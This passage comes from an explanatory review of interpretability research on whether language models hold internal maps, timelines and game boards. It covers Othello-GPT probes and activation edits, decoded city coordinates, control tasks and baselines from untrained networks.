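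The last of these checks tested for memorisation, since a probe with thousands of weights can store a lot about its training examples. Gurnee and Tegmark reduced the activations to a few principal components and trained probes with 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights. As they added components, the rank correlation, which measures only whether places are in the right order, rose much faster than R². They concluded that the model represents space in its own coordinates and that the probe needs the extra weights to convert these into degrees. This is plausible, but components that only separated the continents would also put places in roughly the right order.

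None of these checks rules out a probe that adds up separate features for membership of each country. The researchers tested this possibility by leaving out whole countries. They also looked for single neurons that track location or date, to find out whether the model uses this information. They describe maps and timelines as ingredients of a world model, but say that these do not amount to a dynamic causal model, which would also represent how one event leads to another. They conjecture that such a model is built on top of the maps.

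### Seventeen models and a shuffled map

The basic result has been replicated in newer models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, decoded a map from all 17 models they tested, which came from five families and had between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters. Each prompt had the form "The city of Paris", and a ridge regression predicted latitude and longitude from the last token. R² ranged from about 0.43 to 0.68.

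These scores are well below the earlier ones, and they don't rise with model size. The smallest model scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, and the largest scored 0.58 and 0.45. But the test used only 45 cities, with 36 for training and 9 for testing in each of five rounds. A few badly placed cities could change the models' ranking, and 36 examples are very few for fitting a map of the world. The experiment is good evidence that many models share some geographic signal, but it is too small to rank their maps reliably.

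As a control, Wu and colleagues randomly reassigned the coordinates among the cities 200 times and refitted each time, and R² fell to near zero. Each activation contains far more numbers than there are cities, so a linear fit with a weak enough penalty could match almost any coordinates on the training cities, even shuffled ones. The near-zero scores show that this flexibility alone does not produce good predictions for other cities.

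Shuffling the coordinates can't show why the real ones are predictable. A probe that only recognised Spanish-looking names and placed them in Spain or Latin America would beat chance on the true coordinates. After shuffling, those names would have coordinates from all over the world, and the score would drop to zero, just as it would for a model with a detailed internal map. Shuffling also fails to detect scores inflated by near-duplicates on both sides of the train-test split, such as two buildings on one campus, because it gives them unrelated coordinates.

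Place names do carry clues about location. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that even fixed word vectors, which don't change with context, carry latitude and longitude. Wu and colleagues tested four supposed parallels between language models and brains, and only the map held up consistently. They attribute this to the simplicity of decoding, which doesn't require choosing a neuron or an intervention strength. That simplicity protects the map from the artifacts they were studying, but the decoding could still rely on clues in the names.

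### Where the map wraps around

A flat map drawn from latitude and longitude has an edge at the 180th meridian, but the Earth does not. Suva, the capital of Fiji, lies at about 178 degrees east, and Apia, the capital of Samoa, at about 172 degrees west. They are 10 degrees of longitude apart, but their labels in a regression, 178 and −172, differ by 350. If a model gives the two cities similar activations, a linear probe must give them similar longitudes, so at least one will be badly wrong. A probe that predicted the midpoint of the labels would place both cities at about 3 degrees east, the longitude of Lagos. Few well-known places lie near the 180th meridian, so these errors probably lower R² only slightly.

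The remedy is to predict a point on a globe, using three coordinates instead of two:

x = cos(latitude) · cos(longitude)

y = cos(latitude) · sin(longitude)

z = sin(latitude)

Suva becomes roughly (−0.95, 0.03, −0.31) and Apia (−0.96, −0.14, −0.24), so neighbours have similar labels again.

The best evidence that a language model can have such a closed arrangement comes from the night sky, where objects at opposite edges of a flat star chart can also be close together. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, tested seven models on 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They used 25 prompts about what lies near each object, such as "in star atlases X lies close to", and reduced the activations to their eight strongest components. They then predicted each object's position on a sphere from these components, using a linear regression fitted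 to the other 187 objects. This worked for six of the seven models, with R² reaching 0.65 to 0.85 and median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the better predictions usually landed in or near the right one.

Another test compared a sphere with a flat chart by measuring how much each coordinate of either layout helped to explain the distances between activations. The coordinate that jumps at the chart's edge received a weight of zero or less, so the activations did not contain that break. The layout in the activations was prominent only when the prompt was about neighbours in the sky. With general prompts, such as "X was first observed by", it almost disappeared from the top eight components.

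The evidence for the Earth's longitude is more tentative. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings, the single vectors that commercial models return for a piece of text. The researchers made each axis by taking pairs of places from opposite extremes, subtracting one vector from the other and adding up the differences. They then ranked other places by how well their vectors lined up with the axis. With only two pairs per axis, the ranking scores correlated with true longitude at 0.94 and with latitude at 0.80. A recognisable map therefore doesn't require thousands of labelled examples, although the researchers stretched the scores to fit the true range of coordinates before plotting them. The Statue of Liberty landed far from New York, possibly because it has many replicas or because "statue" and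 "liberty" are common words.

To look for a loop, they divided the world's longitudes into three arcs: Manhattan to Budapest, Budapest to Tokyo, and Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. The order of cities was most accurate on the Pacific arc, which crosses the edge of the usual map. But they scored each arc separately, so the result doesn't show that the three arcs form a loop.

### Timelines and their limits

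Feuerstein and colleagues used the same method to order State of the Union addresses and several years of news articles by date. It worked well for dates between the examples that defined the axis, but not reliably for earlier or later ones. They suggest that the axis follows the changing subjects of the news during a particular period and is not a general scale of time. Gurnee and Tegmark's main timeline scores also measure interpolation, because they come from random splits in which the test dates fall within the range of the training dates.

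The date itself may also be the wrong target for a probe. In the probes described so far, the researcher chooses the target and the regression finds the weights. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, fitted the target as well, searching among smooth functions of the date or location for those a linear probe can predict best. On Gurnee and Tegmark's entertainment and US data, linear probes could predict many such functions from the activations of the smallest Llama-2 model, some of them more accurately than the dates or coordinates themselves. After a rotation that made them easier to interpret, the functions of time roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and many functions of location picked out individual US states.

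On this account, the straight timeline is a projection of a curve that bends through several dimensions, and the map is a projection of a bent sheet. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) attributes similar curves and sheets to word statistics. The functions that pick out states are also consistent with the suspicion that part of the map consists of region labels.

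### Scenes and invented towns

For maps of real places, it is always unclear how much a model could infer from a familiar name. Two experiments avoid this problem by giving the model the layout in text.

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model short scenes such as "The cup is above the table". The scenes combined 61 objects with six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly. That alone means little, because a probe could simply detect the word "above" in the prompt.

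If the model had a spatial layout, "left" and "right" should point in opposite directions, and "above" plus "right" should give the direction for a diagonal position. In the full activations at layer 24, left and right were almost exactly opposite, scoring 0.96 out of 1, but above and below scored only 0.45, and in front and behind 0.11. After the researchers reduced the six directions to three principal components, all three pairs scored at least 0.98. For the diagonals, the average similarity between the sum and the actual direction also rose, from 0.40 in the full activations to 0.99 in the reduced space. The three-dimensional diagrams therefore show a small part of the activations in which the relations are orderly, and leave out much of what distinguishes them.

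Tehenan and colleagues also added these directions to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74.3% of cases. It matched every time for above, below and left, but only 5% of the time for behind. The scenes were static, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model can update a layout when something moves, as Othello-GPT must.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) placed 1,024 invented locations on a 100 by 100 kilometre grid. They continued training a small Qwen model on sentences giving the distance and compass bearing between pairs of locations, but never their coordinates. The locations had arbitrary identifiers, so the model could not use spelling or earlier associations to place them. They then trained a nonlinear probe on 90% of the locations and tested it on the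 rest. The extra training raised the probe's R² from about zero to 1.00, to two decimal places, and reduced its average error from 39 kilometres to 1.2.

The model had been trained on many sentences about the test locations, although the probe had not been trained on those locations. A nonlinear probe might also do some of the geometry itself by combining stored distances into a position. But Xia and colleagues also found, without using a probe, that distances between the model's internal vectors closely followed distances on the map. A language model can therefore combine scattered local statements into a consistent layout, but this may not happen with ordinary text, which rarely gives exact bearings.

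### Inside a city

New York City had the lowest scores in the original study. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model had the greatest advantage there and suggested that even larger models might form detailed maps of individual cities. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reproduces the 7-billion-parameter model's score almost exactly, at 0.218 against the published 0.219, and compares the published scores with a baseline that uses only the spelling of the names. It suggests that larger models may instead make better use of clues in the names, since the scores at this scale aren't enough to distinguish those clues from a map of the city.

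In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the question using text that models generate. For each of Los Angeles and London, they collected more than 220,000 pairs of coordinates and short descriptions, such as "a short walk from the beach", from Airbnb listings. They divided each city into a grid, with cells about 500 metres across in Los Angeles and 1.2 kilometres in London, and withheld a fifth of the cells. They fine-tuned three models on the remaining cells, then had them describe locations in the withheld ones.

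Before fine-tuning, even in the cells later used for training, the models' descriptions scored worse than randomly chosen listings in five of six cases on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. The comparison slightly favors the random listings, which already have the right style, but it gives no sign of a usable city map in the original models. After fine-tuning, most versions beat a baseline that copied descriptions from the four nearest training locations. In Los Angeles, for example, the fine-tuned Gemma model scored 0.542 in the withheld cells when it received coordinates as text, against 0.521 for copying. Replacing the text with a continuous numerical encoding of the location raised the score to 0.545.

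Chu and colleagues also sorted the models' internal states into ten clusters and coloured a map of the city by cluster. The colours were scattered for the untuned models but formed large connected patches for those with the continuous encoding. The clustering did not use coordinates, but the encoding gives nearby locations similar inputs, so some of the smoothness was already in the inputs.

### Readable locations and correct answers

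The quality of the map decoded from a model's activations does not reliably predict how accurately the model answers questions about positions. Of the seven models Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested, only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had activations that gave a poor map of the sky, yet when asked directly for coordinates it placed over 70% of the objects to within one degree. The other models also gave far more accurate coordinates in their answers than the probes could recover. At least some of the positional information in the models' answers must therefore come from somewhere other than the decoded layout, or from computation after the prompt.

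Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, used linear probes to read relations such as "west of" and "close to" between small administrative areas in Britain. This worked in most of the models they tested, even for a part of the country the probes hadn't been trained on. But the same models often contradicted themselves when asked paired questions, such as whether one place was west of another and then whether it was east of it.

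## Intervening on the internal board and tracing how it is computed

An accurate probe doesn't guarantee accurate answers, because a network need not use everything that a probe can read. Suppose a later part of the network responds only to the weighted sum w · x of an activation x, and the colour of D5 lies along a direction d at right angles to w. A probe that measures the activation along d can read the colour perfectly. But adding any multiple of d, which changes the colour, has no effect on that later part, because w · d is zero:

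w · (x + αd) = w · x + α(w · d) = w · x

The one-layer models that Hazineh and colleagues trained behave much like this. The board can be read from their internal states, but editing it there does not change their predicted moves to match. The residual stream can still hold by-products of earlier steps that no later step uses.

Intervening on the internal board tests directly whether the model uses it to predict moves. Researchers change the activation partway through a run so that the probe reads a different board. They then run the remaining layers and check whether the predicted moves fit the new board or the old one.

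### Changing one square

Li and colleagues made the first such edits with their nonlinear probe. Training a probe changes its weights and leaves the activations alone. For an edit, Li and colleagues did the reverse, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the activation:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the board that the probe reads, and B′ is the board the researchers want it to read, which differs from the real one in a single square. L is the cross-entropy loss, which measures how far the reading is from B′. The derivative gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step of size α in the opposite direction brings the reading closer to B′, and a few steps are usually enough.

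The intervention changed only the activation at the latest move, but at every layer from the fourth to the eighth. Editing a single layer is unlikely to work, because later layers also draw on activations at earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. In one example, the next layer turned the edited disc back to its original colour, and the disc kept the new colour only after repeated edits in later layers. The starting layer also matters, because the earliest layers do not yet represent the board reliably, and starting in the last layers leaves too little computation to turn the new board into moves.

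Suppose an edit turns D5 back to white after the opening move C5:

```
   After C5           D5 edited to white
   3 4 5 6            3 4 5 6
C  . . B .         C  . . B .
D  . B B .         D  . B W .
E  . W B .         E  . W B .
F  . . . .         F  . . . .
```

White's legal replies change from C4, C6 and E6 to B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. C6 is no longer legal because it relied on outflanking a black disc on D5. B5, D3 and F5 become legal because D5 is now the white disc at the far end of a line. No real game can reach this position, since Black cannot play C5 without flipping D5.

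Li and colleagues score an edit by comparing the legal moves on the edited board, of which there are five here, with the model's five most probable moves. The error is the number of illegal moves on the model's list plus the number of legal moves missing from it. If the list were B5, C4, C6, E6 and F5, it would wrongly include C6 and omit D3, for an error of 2. Without an edit, the list would probably be C4, C6, E6 and two squares that are illegal on the original board. If those two squares were also illegal on the edited board, the error would be 6.

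Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that led to positions reachable in legal play and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. The average number of errors per board was 0.12 for reachable positions and 0.06 for unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without an edit. Under this scoring rule, every wrong inclusion comes with an omission, so a board with any error has at least two. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at most 6% of the reachable boards had an error.

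The unreachable boards are the harder test, because the model cannot have learned from its training games which moves follow them. But changing one disc leaves most of the board as it was, so smaller parts of these boards are still familiar. Gradient descent can also find strange activations that satisfy a probe for the wrong reasons. However, the loss in the formula depends only on the board, so the model's correct moves cannot be the result of optimising for those moves directly.

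### Adding one vector

Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with a single addition:

x′ = x + αd

The vector d is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and α sets the strength of the edit. In the example White is to move, so turning D5 white means adding the direction for "mine on D5". They added the vector at each layer and used the same scoring rule on 1,000 cases. They also tried erasing discs, which no Othello move can do.

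| Edit | Method | Error without edit | Error with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change colour, reachable boards | gradient descent | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change colour, unreachable boards | gradient descent | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change colour | vector addition | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | gradient descent | 2.73 | 0.11 |
| Erase a disc | vector addition | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The two methods work about equally well for changing a disc's colour. The addition is better evidence because the researchers fix the direction in advance, from a probe trained only to label squares, and use the same direction for every game. If this direction were merely correlated with the disc's colour, adding it would be unlikely to produce the correct new list of moves.

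This method also fails if researchers edit too few layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still use information from before the edit, or that the network corrects for some changes to its computation. Baldwin (2024) trained linear probes again in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also achieved nearly perfect edits.

### Latent saliency maps

Li and colleagues used their edits to make another kind of board picture, the latent saliency map, which shows how much each square contributes to a predicted move. They first record the probability p₀ that the model gives to the move. They then edit one square, s, run the rest of the network and record the new probability pₛ. The square's score is

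Sₛ = p₀ − pₛ

They restore the original activation and repeat the process for each remaining square. Finally, they subtract the board's average score from each square's score and colour the squares, using red for those where altering them makes the move less likely.

After the opening C5, White has three legal replies, including C6, and a perfect model of random play would give each a probability of one third. Turning D5 white makes C6 illegal, as does turning E4 black, which removes the white disc at the other end of the line. Both squares therefore score 0.33, the full drop in C6's probability. Turning D4 white leaves C6 legal but raises the number of legal moves to five (B6, C6, D6, E6 and F6). The probability of C6 then falls to 0.20, so D4 scores 0.13 although it plays no part in making C6 legal. A square can therefore be faintly coloured on a map because changing its disc adds legal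 moves, which lowers the probability of each one.

For the model trained on random games, the squares that made the predicted move legal almost always scored higher than the others. An experienced player could probably tell from these maps that the model had learned to make legal moves. For the championship model, these squares usually scored highly too, but so did many others. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, since expert moves depend on features of the whole board. That is plausible, but their probe was also less accurate on this model, so some of the additional high scores may come from imprecise edits.

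The maps can also miss squares that matter. If a move outflanks two discs in a row, only the one next to the new disc gets a high score, because changing the farther disc to the player's own colour shortens the line but leaves the move legal. Li and colleagues describe the rule as an AND within each line and an OR across lines. Changing one square at a time reveals the AND but can hide the OR. If a move outflanks discs along two lines, breaking either line alone leaves the move legal, so both may look irrelevant.

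### How the model gets from moves to a board

These edits show that later layers use the board, but not how earlier layers compute it. The empty squares are the easiest part to explain. In the first layer, attention heads copy information about past moves to the current position. Nanda and colleagues compared what the heads write for each played square with the probe's "empty" direction for that square and found that the two were nearly opposite, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. A probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before this attention step and 98.9% immediately after it.

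Colours are harder to compute, because Othello-GPT has to work out each board largely from scratch. The finished board for move 29, for example, exists only in the later layers, and the early layers at move 30 receive no input from those layers, so they can't update that board.

The model uses the signal found by the probe for newly flipped discs to work out their new colour. Nanda and colleagues tested this by choosing one of these discs at random in each test position and subtracting its "flipped" direction from the activation. After C5, for example, subtracting the direction for D5 should produce the same new replies as turning D5 white. Over their test cases, the subtraction reduced the average error from 1.686 to 0.486. Direct edits to the internal board leave a much smaller error, so the model probably has other ways of working out the new colour too.

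Li and colleagues also sorted their probe results by how long each square had been in its current state. Probes of moderate size were most accurate for squares that had changed some time ago, and less accurate for squares that had just changed or had stayed the same for many moves. A program that stored the board exactly would show neither drop in accuracy. However, these probes used black and white labels, so part of the pattern may reflect how hard those labels are to read.

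### Moves before the board

If the model always computed the board before the legal moves, the full board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found the first layer at which their probe labelled all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the model's final output matrix to each intermediate layer and found the first one whose top predictions were exactly the legal moves.

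From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared first, and they did so more often towards the end of the game. A player doesn't need the whole board to find the legal moves, so Nanda and colleagues repeated the test, first requiring only 90% of the squares to be correct, and then only the squares that made each legal move possible. The moves still sometimes appeared first.

Shortcuts become more useful late in the game because few squares are empty and a growing share of them are legal moves. The model might combine "this square is empty" with "my discs surround it". But it still uses its internal board at this stage. When Nanda and colleagues edited that board in 1,000 positions from after move 30, the average error fell from 1.988 to 0.112.

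The model may contain several circuits for finding legal moves, or it may make a rough guess early and correct it with the board in later layers. The probe's accuracy also falls near the end of the game. The model may compute the board less accurately because it has shortcuts, or it may have learned shortcuts because the board is hard to compute late in the game. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

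### Many small rules

In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules. One of their examples is a neuron in the second layer that responds when a player has just taken A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the internal board towards "theirs" on B4, C4 and D4.

This rule is often right, because a move at the end of a line often flips the discs along it. But A4 might have been legal because of a different line, in which case B4 could still be "mine". Other neurons would then have to outweigh the mistake. The rule also covers only one stretch of the board, so the model needs other neurons for similar lines elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found neurons in later layers that detect particular patterns of discs that make a move legal, and confirmed by intervention that these neurons affect the predicted moves.

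*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extends this work to whole layers. For each neuron, the researchers used 6,000 games to train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict how strongly the neuron would respond. The questions could be about the contents of any square, the latest move or the discs it flipped, and each tree had at most four questions in a row. The paths that led to a strong response gave a readable rule, such as "respond if C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" (columns in this study are numbered from 0).

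In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The other neurons may follow longer rules, respond to quantities with more than two possible values, or work only in groups. The study also cites a 2025 analysis by Jim Maar, which found circuits that carry changes of ownership across many moves and do not fit a description based on local rules.

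A tree can predict a neuron's output without identifying what the neuron does, so the researchers tested the rules by replacing the outputs of the well-explained neurons with the trees' predictions. The model still predicted legal moves accurately. Accuracy fell sharply when they instead removed those neurons, especially those in the sixth and seventh layers.

In the other, more specific test, they chose two patterns of discs for each of the 60 playable squares, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column, either of which would make a move there legal. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, then compared positions containing only that pattern (the targeted cases) with positions containing only the other (the control cases). For the 48 squares outside the central area, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the targeted cases and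 0.76% of the control cases. It fell below 10% in 34.4% of the targeted cases and 7.9% of the control cases.

The tenfold difference in the first comparison shows that the neurons are fairly specific to their patterns. But in about two thirds of the targeted cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also support it. The difference was smaller when the researchers included the 12 squares nearest the centre, where the computation seems to be spread across more neurons.

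### Can local rules amount to a board?

On one view, a model that needs separate neurons for separate stretches of the board has not represented Othello's outflanking rule in its general form. Someone who understands the game knows a single rule and can apply it to any line, including one on a larger board. On this view, the decoded board summarizes many local guesses that are usually good but can be wrong in unusual positions. Such errors would explain why a network with 25 million parameters still makes occasional illegal moves that a short program would never make.

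The other answer is that how a model computes a board does not affect whether the result is a board. Because a transformer works in parallel, even an exact method would probably look like a large number of local checks. A conventional program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of such checks, and someone who saw only the individual operations might struggle to recognise the general rule behind them.

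Many of the local rules seem to read from and write to a shared record of the 64 squares. Editing the board directions to change one square makes the model's predictions match the new position, even if no game can reach it. The edit would have little effect if the rules led straight from the move list to the legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* also describes the rules as operating on an internal board, along with other computation that its decision trees do not capture.

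The edits don't show that the model has a general rule for flipping discs, because they supply the finished result and skip the step that would have used the rule. A better test would be to find positions where the known local rules give wrong answers and check whether the model's mistakes are concentrated there.

### Neurons for places and dates

Researchers have no complete list of correct outputs for checking an edited map in a language model, so they have had to use less direct tests. Gurnee and Tegmark first looked for single neurons in Llama-2 whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probes for location or date. They projected the activations for their places and dated items onto these neurons' weights, and the results correlated with the true coordinates or dates. For one neuron in the smallest model, the correlation with the release dates of songs,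 films and books was 0.77.

These neurons are useful evidence because their weights come from ordinary training on text, whereas a probe is trained on real coordinates. But the researchers used the probes to choose the neurons from very many candidates. A neuron might also follow longitude only because it responds mainly to a few regions that happen to lie in the right order.

They tested whether the date neuron affects the model's output by using prompts saying that a well-known work "was written in 19", so that the next digit would set the decade. When they held the neuron at a series of fixed values, the predicted decade changed for all three works they tried (a song, a film and a book). For comparison, they repeated this with nine arbitrary neurons from the same layer. The experiment shows that one neuron can shift a predicted date, but three famous works are a small sample, and arbitrary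 neurons are a weak control if they normally have little effect on any output.

Gurnee and Tegmark also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, while the model read Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten places in the text where this most worsened the model's prediction of the next token. For one space neuron, all ten concerned climate, and in seven of them the model had to predict a code from the Köppen climate classification. The largest increase in loss was 2.1, which on the usual logarithmic scale means that the correct token became about eight times less likely. For the other space neuron, the correct word was "Europe" in five of the ten cases, including a sentence that called Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe.

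The lists for the time neurons consist mostly of titles, such as the name of the album that a 1993 single came from. Even for the neuron that shifted decades, the model had to complete a year in only two of the ten cases. All four neurons clearly matter for text about places or culture. But lists of the worst cases don't show a neuron's average effect, and a neuron that helps to predict "Europe" might represent membership in a region rather than a position on a map.

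### Moving cities and birth years

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, applied the gradient method to geography. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters), then adjusted the activation for a city until the probe's output changed to different coordinates. In the first experiment, a separate classifier predicted the city's country from the model's last layer. The classifier's accuracy rose when they moved the internal location closer to the true one and fell when they moved it farther away. Random changes had no effect.

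They also gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the answer. The experiment shows that later layers pass on some of the edited information. It doesn't show that the model uses this information to write text, because the researchers had trained the classifier themselves.

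Chen and colleagues tested the effect on the model's own output with prompts that ended "is located in the country of". Editing the model's internal states to move cities towards their true locations raised next-word accuracy by only 0.0018, or about one extra correct answer in 550. Moving the cities away reduced accuracy almost to zero. Chen and colleagues take this drop as evidence that the model relies on its spatial representation, and suggest that the gain was small because the model was already performing close to its limit.

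The drop is hard to interpret because each of the 80 steps pushed the activation further from its normal range, and the procedure didn't limit how far. If the activation were distorted enough, the model would give wrong answers about anything. A better control would be to push the activation equally far in a direction unrelated to geography, then check whether the model could still name the country.

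In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama-2 for numerical facts about well-known people and places, such as a birth year, a population or a longitude. They looked for directions in the activations that predicted the model's own answers, whether or not those were correct. Seven directions predicted the birth years it gave with an R² of 0.91.

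They then added varying amounts of one direction at a time to the activations for 100 new names and recorded the model's answers. The model normally gives Karl Popper's birth year correctly as 1902. With edits along one direction, its answers ranged from 1880 to 2012 and almost always moved in the expected order. Along another, they fell to 1619 and then rose again as the edit became stronger. When the model was asked for the population of Zittau, a German town, edits took its answer from 40,000 to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth.

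For the 13-billion-parameter model, the average rank correlation between the size of the edit and the answer was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.55 for longitude. The jump at the 180th meridian probably explains little of this gap, since it affects few places. The result suggests that the model's answers depend less on a single east–west direction than one might expect from the decoded maps.

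The edits also changed answers about other properties. Averaged over the tested properties, the correlation was 0.85 for the targeted property and 0.58 for the others. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the two correlations were closer, at 0.65 and 0.53. Some overlap is reasonable, since a later birth normally means a later death. But much of the effect may come from a general direction for larger or smaller numbers, which the model uses differently depending on the question.

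This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from board edits. An Othello edit must produce a complete list of legal moves, and a side effect on another square would often add an error to the score. The rank correlation for birth years requires only that larger edits tend to give later answers, and it doesn't measure side effects. Neither study moved a city to chosen coordinates and got the matching location as an answer.

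Part of the difference comes from the subject matter. Changing the colour of D5 has exact consequences under the rules of Othello, but it is unclear what a model should answer about Tokyo if the city's coordinates are changed to those of Buenos Aires. The model has presumably also learned, as a separate fact, that Tokyo is in Japan, so it could use coordinates for some purposes and still give the same country.

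### Edits to layouts described in text

Layouts described in a prompt avoid this problem, since the model has no earlier facts about them. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that, for such layouts, replacing activations in the middle layers reliably shifted the output towards a different path through the described space. But the probes read the relevant positions with an R² of at most 0.40, and the information faded in later layers. The study concludes that the models build partial spatial representations for some tasks and make limited use of them.

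Edits had more predictable effects in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026). Models with more than about ten billion parameters could infer relationships that a prompt implied but did not state. The models stored the relationships mainly as links between pairs of items and combined them when a question required it, without first placing everything in a shared coordinate system. The researchers altered a small set of the stored entries that attention looks up, implanting "false memories" that predictably changed the models' answers. A successful edit can therefore show that a model uses spatial information without showing that it stores that information as a map.

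## How much of each picture the input already gives away

Researchers have edited internal boards far more convincingly than internal maps, so the main evidence for most of the pictures is still a probe's accuracy. A probe can accurately predict a property that the network has not worked out. The probe may have learned to do the task itself. The network may have passed its input along in a readable form, which even a network with random weights does to some extent. The labels may be easy to guess from simple cues, such as the number of moves played or the spelling of a name. Researchers check for these possibilities by training the probe on meaningless labels, by swapping in an untrained network, and by predicting the labels without any network.

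### Control tasks

The best-known test of whether a probe has learned the task itself comes from linguistics. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Dog" might become an adverb, for example, and it would remain one in every sentence. These tags follow no pattern, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

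selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. This probe's accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because it learned random tags nearly as well. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

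The large nonlinear probe also often mislabelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plurals. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe extracted "proper noun" and "looks plural" separately from the activations and combined them itself. Nonlinear Othello probes may similarly compute "black" by combining "mine" with whose turn it is.

Selectivity has weaknesses as a measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) describes a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. This table does very well on control tasks without learning any parameters, so control tasks measure memory for individual words rather than the ability to compute something. A probe with two hidden units can memorise very little, but it can still compute the colour of an Othello disc.

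*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model. The method assumes that this accuracy depends only on the probe, in which case it should not have changed. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property. Hewitt and Liang measured a selectivity of 20.6 on a version of ELMo that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers that combine words.

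Control tasks are also hard to apply to boards and maps. They work for parts of speech because most words in the test data also occur in the training data. But place names generally appear only once in a dataset, and Othello games almost never repeat after the opening. If every place had random coordinates, even a probe with unlimited memory could not predict those of a new place. Wu and colleagues got near-zero scores when they shuffled the coordinates of cities, but any probe should score near zero on that test, so the result does not measure how much of the task a probe can do by itself.

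### Networks with random weights

A more useful comparison for Othello keeps the real labels and the same kind of probe but replaces the trained network with an untrained copy. The copy still turns each move into its own random vector and mixes the vectors of earlier moves into later ones. A probe can partly separate these vectors and detect which squares have been played.

Li and colleagues found that linear probes on an untrained Othello-GPT mislabelled between 26.7% and 28.9% of squares, depending on the layer. Nonlinear probes mislabelled 25.4% to 26.4%. Both are far better than always answering "empty", but no better than marking the occupied squares correctly and guessing their colours, which gives an error of about 24%.

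Training the network improved the nonlinear probe's results far more than the linear probe's. At layer 3, where the linear black/white probe did best, its error fell from 27.6% on the untrained network to 20.4% on the trained one. At layer 7, where the nonlinear probe did best, its error fell from 26.2% to 1.7%, or from about 17 wrong squares per board to about one. The nonlinear probe had the same capacity in both cases, so it could not have produced the accurate boards from just any record of the moves.

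This doesn't prove that the trained network computed the whole board itself. Random weights may scramble the moves too badly for any small probe to use. A trained network may arrange the information so that the probe only has to do the last step, such as converting "mine" and "theirs" into black and white.

Nanda and colleagues report that their linear probe on an untrained model was only 34% to 37% accurate, compared with 71% to 73% for the linear probes Li and colleagues trained on untrained models. Always answering "empty" would score around 50%, and a trained probe should do at least that well. A score near 35% is closer to that of choosing randomly among three labels. If Nanda and colleagues had averaged accuracy equally over the three classes, an uninformative probe would score 33%, but their other results look like ordinary accuracy. They describe the baseline only as a linear probe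 trained on a randomly initialised model, and the difference remains unexplained. The higher figure is the more plausible baseline, as Karvonen's probes on untrained chess networks also scored about 75%.

### A board grid from an untrained network

Li and colleagues drew a bent grid from their probe weights, but their plot for an untrained network also shows a grid, though a somewhat jumbled one. The bent grid therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has laid out the board in its internal space.

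The labels can explain this. The ridge regressions used for maps have a simple formula for their weights, and the same formula applied to one square s of the board would be

wₛ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀyₛ

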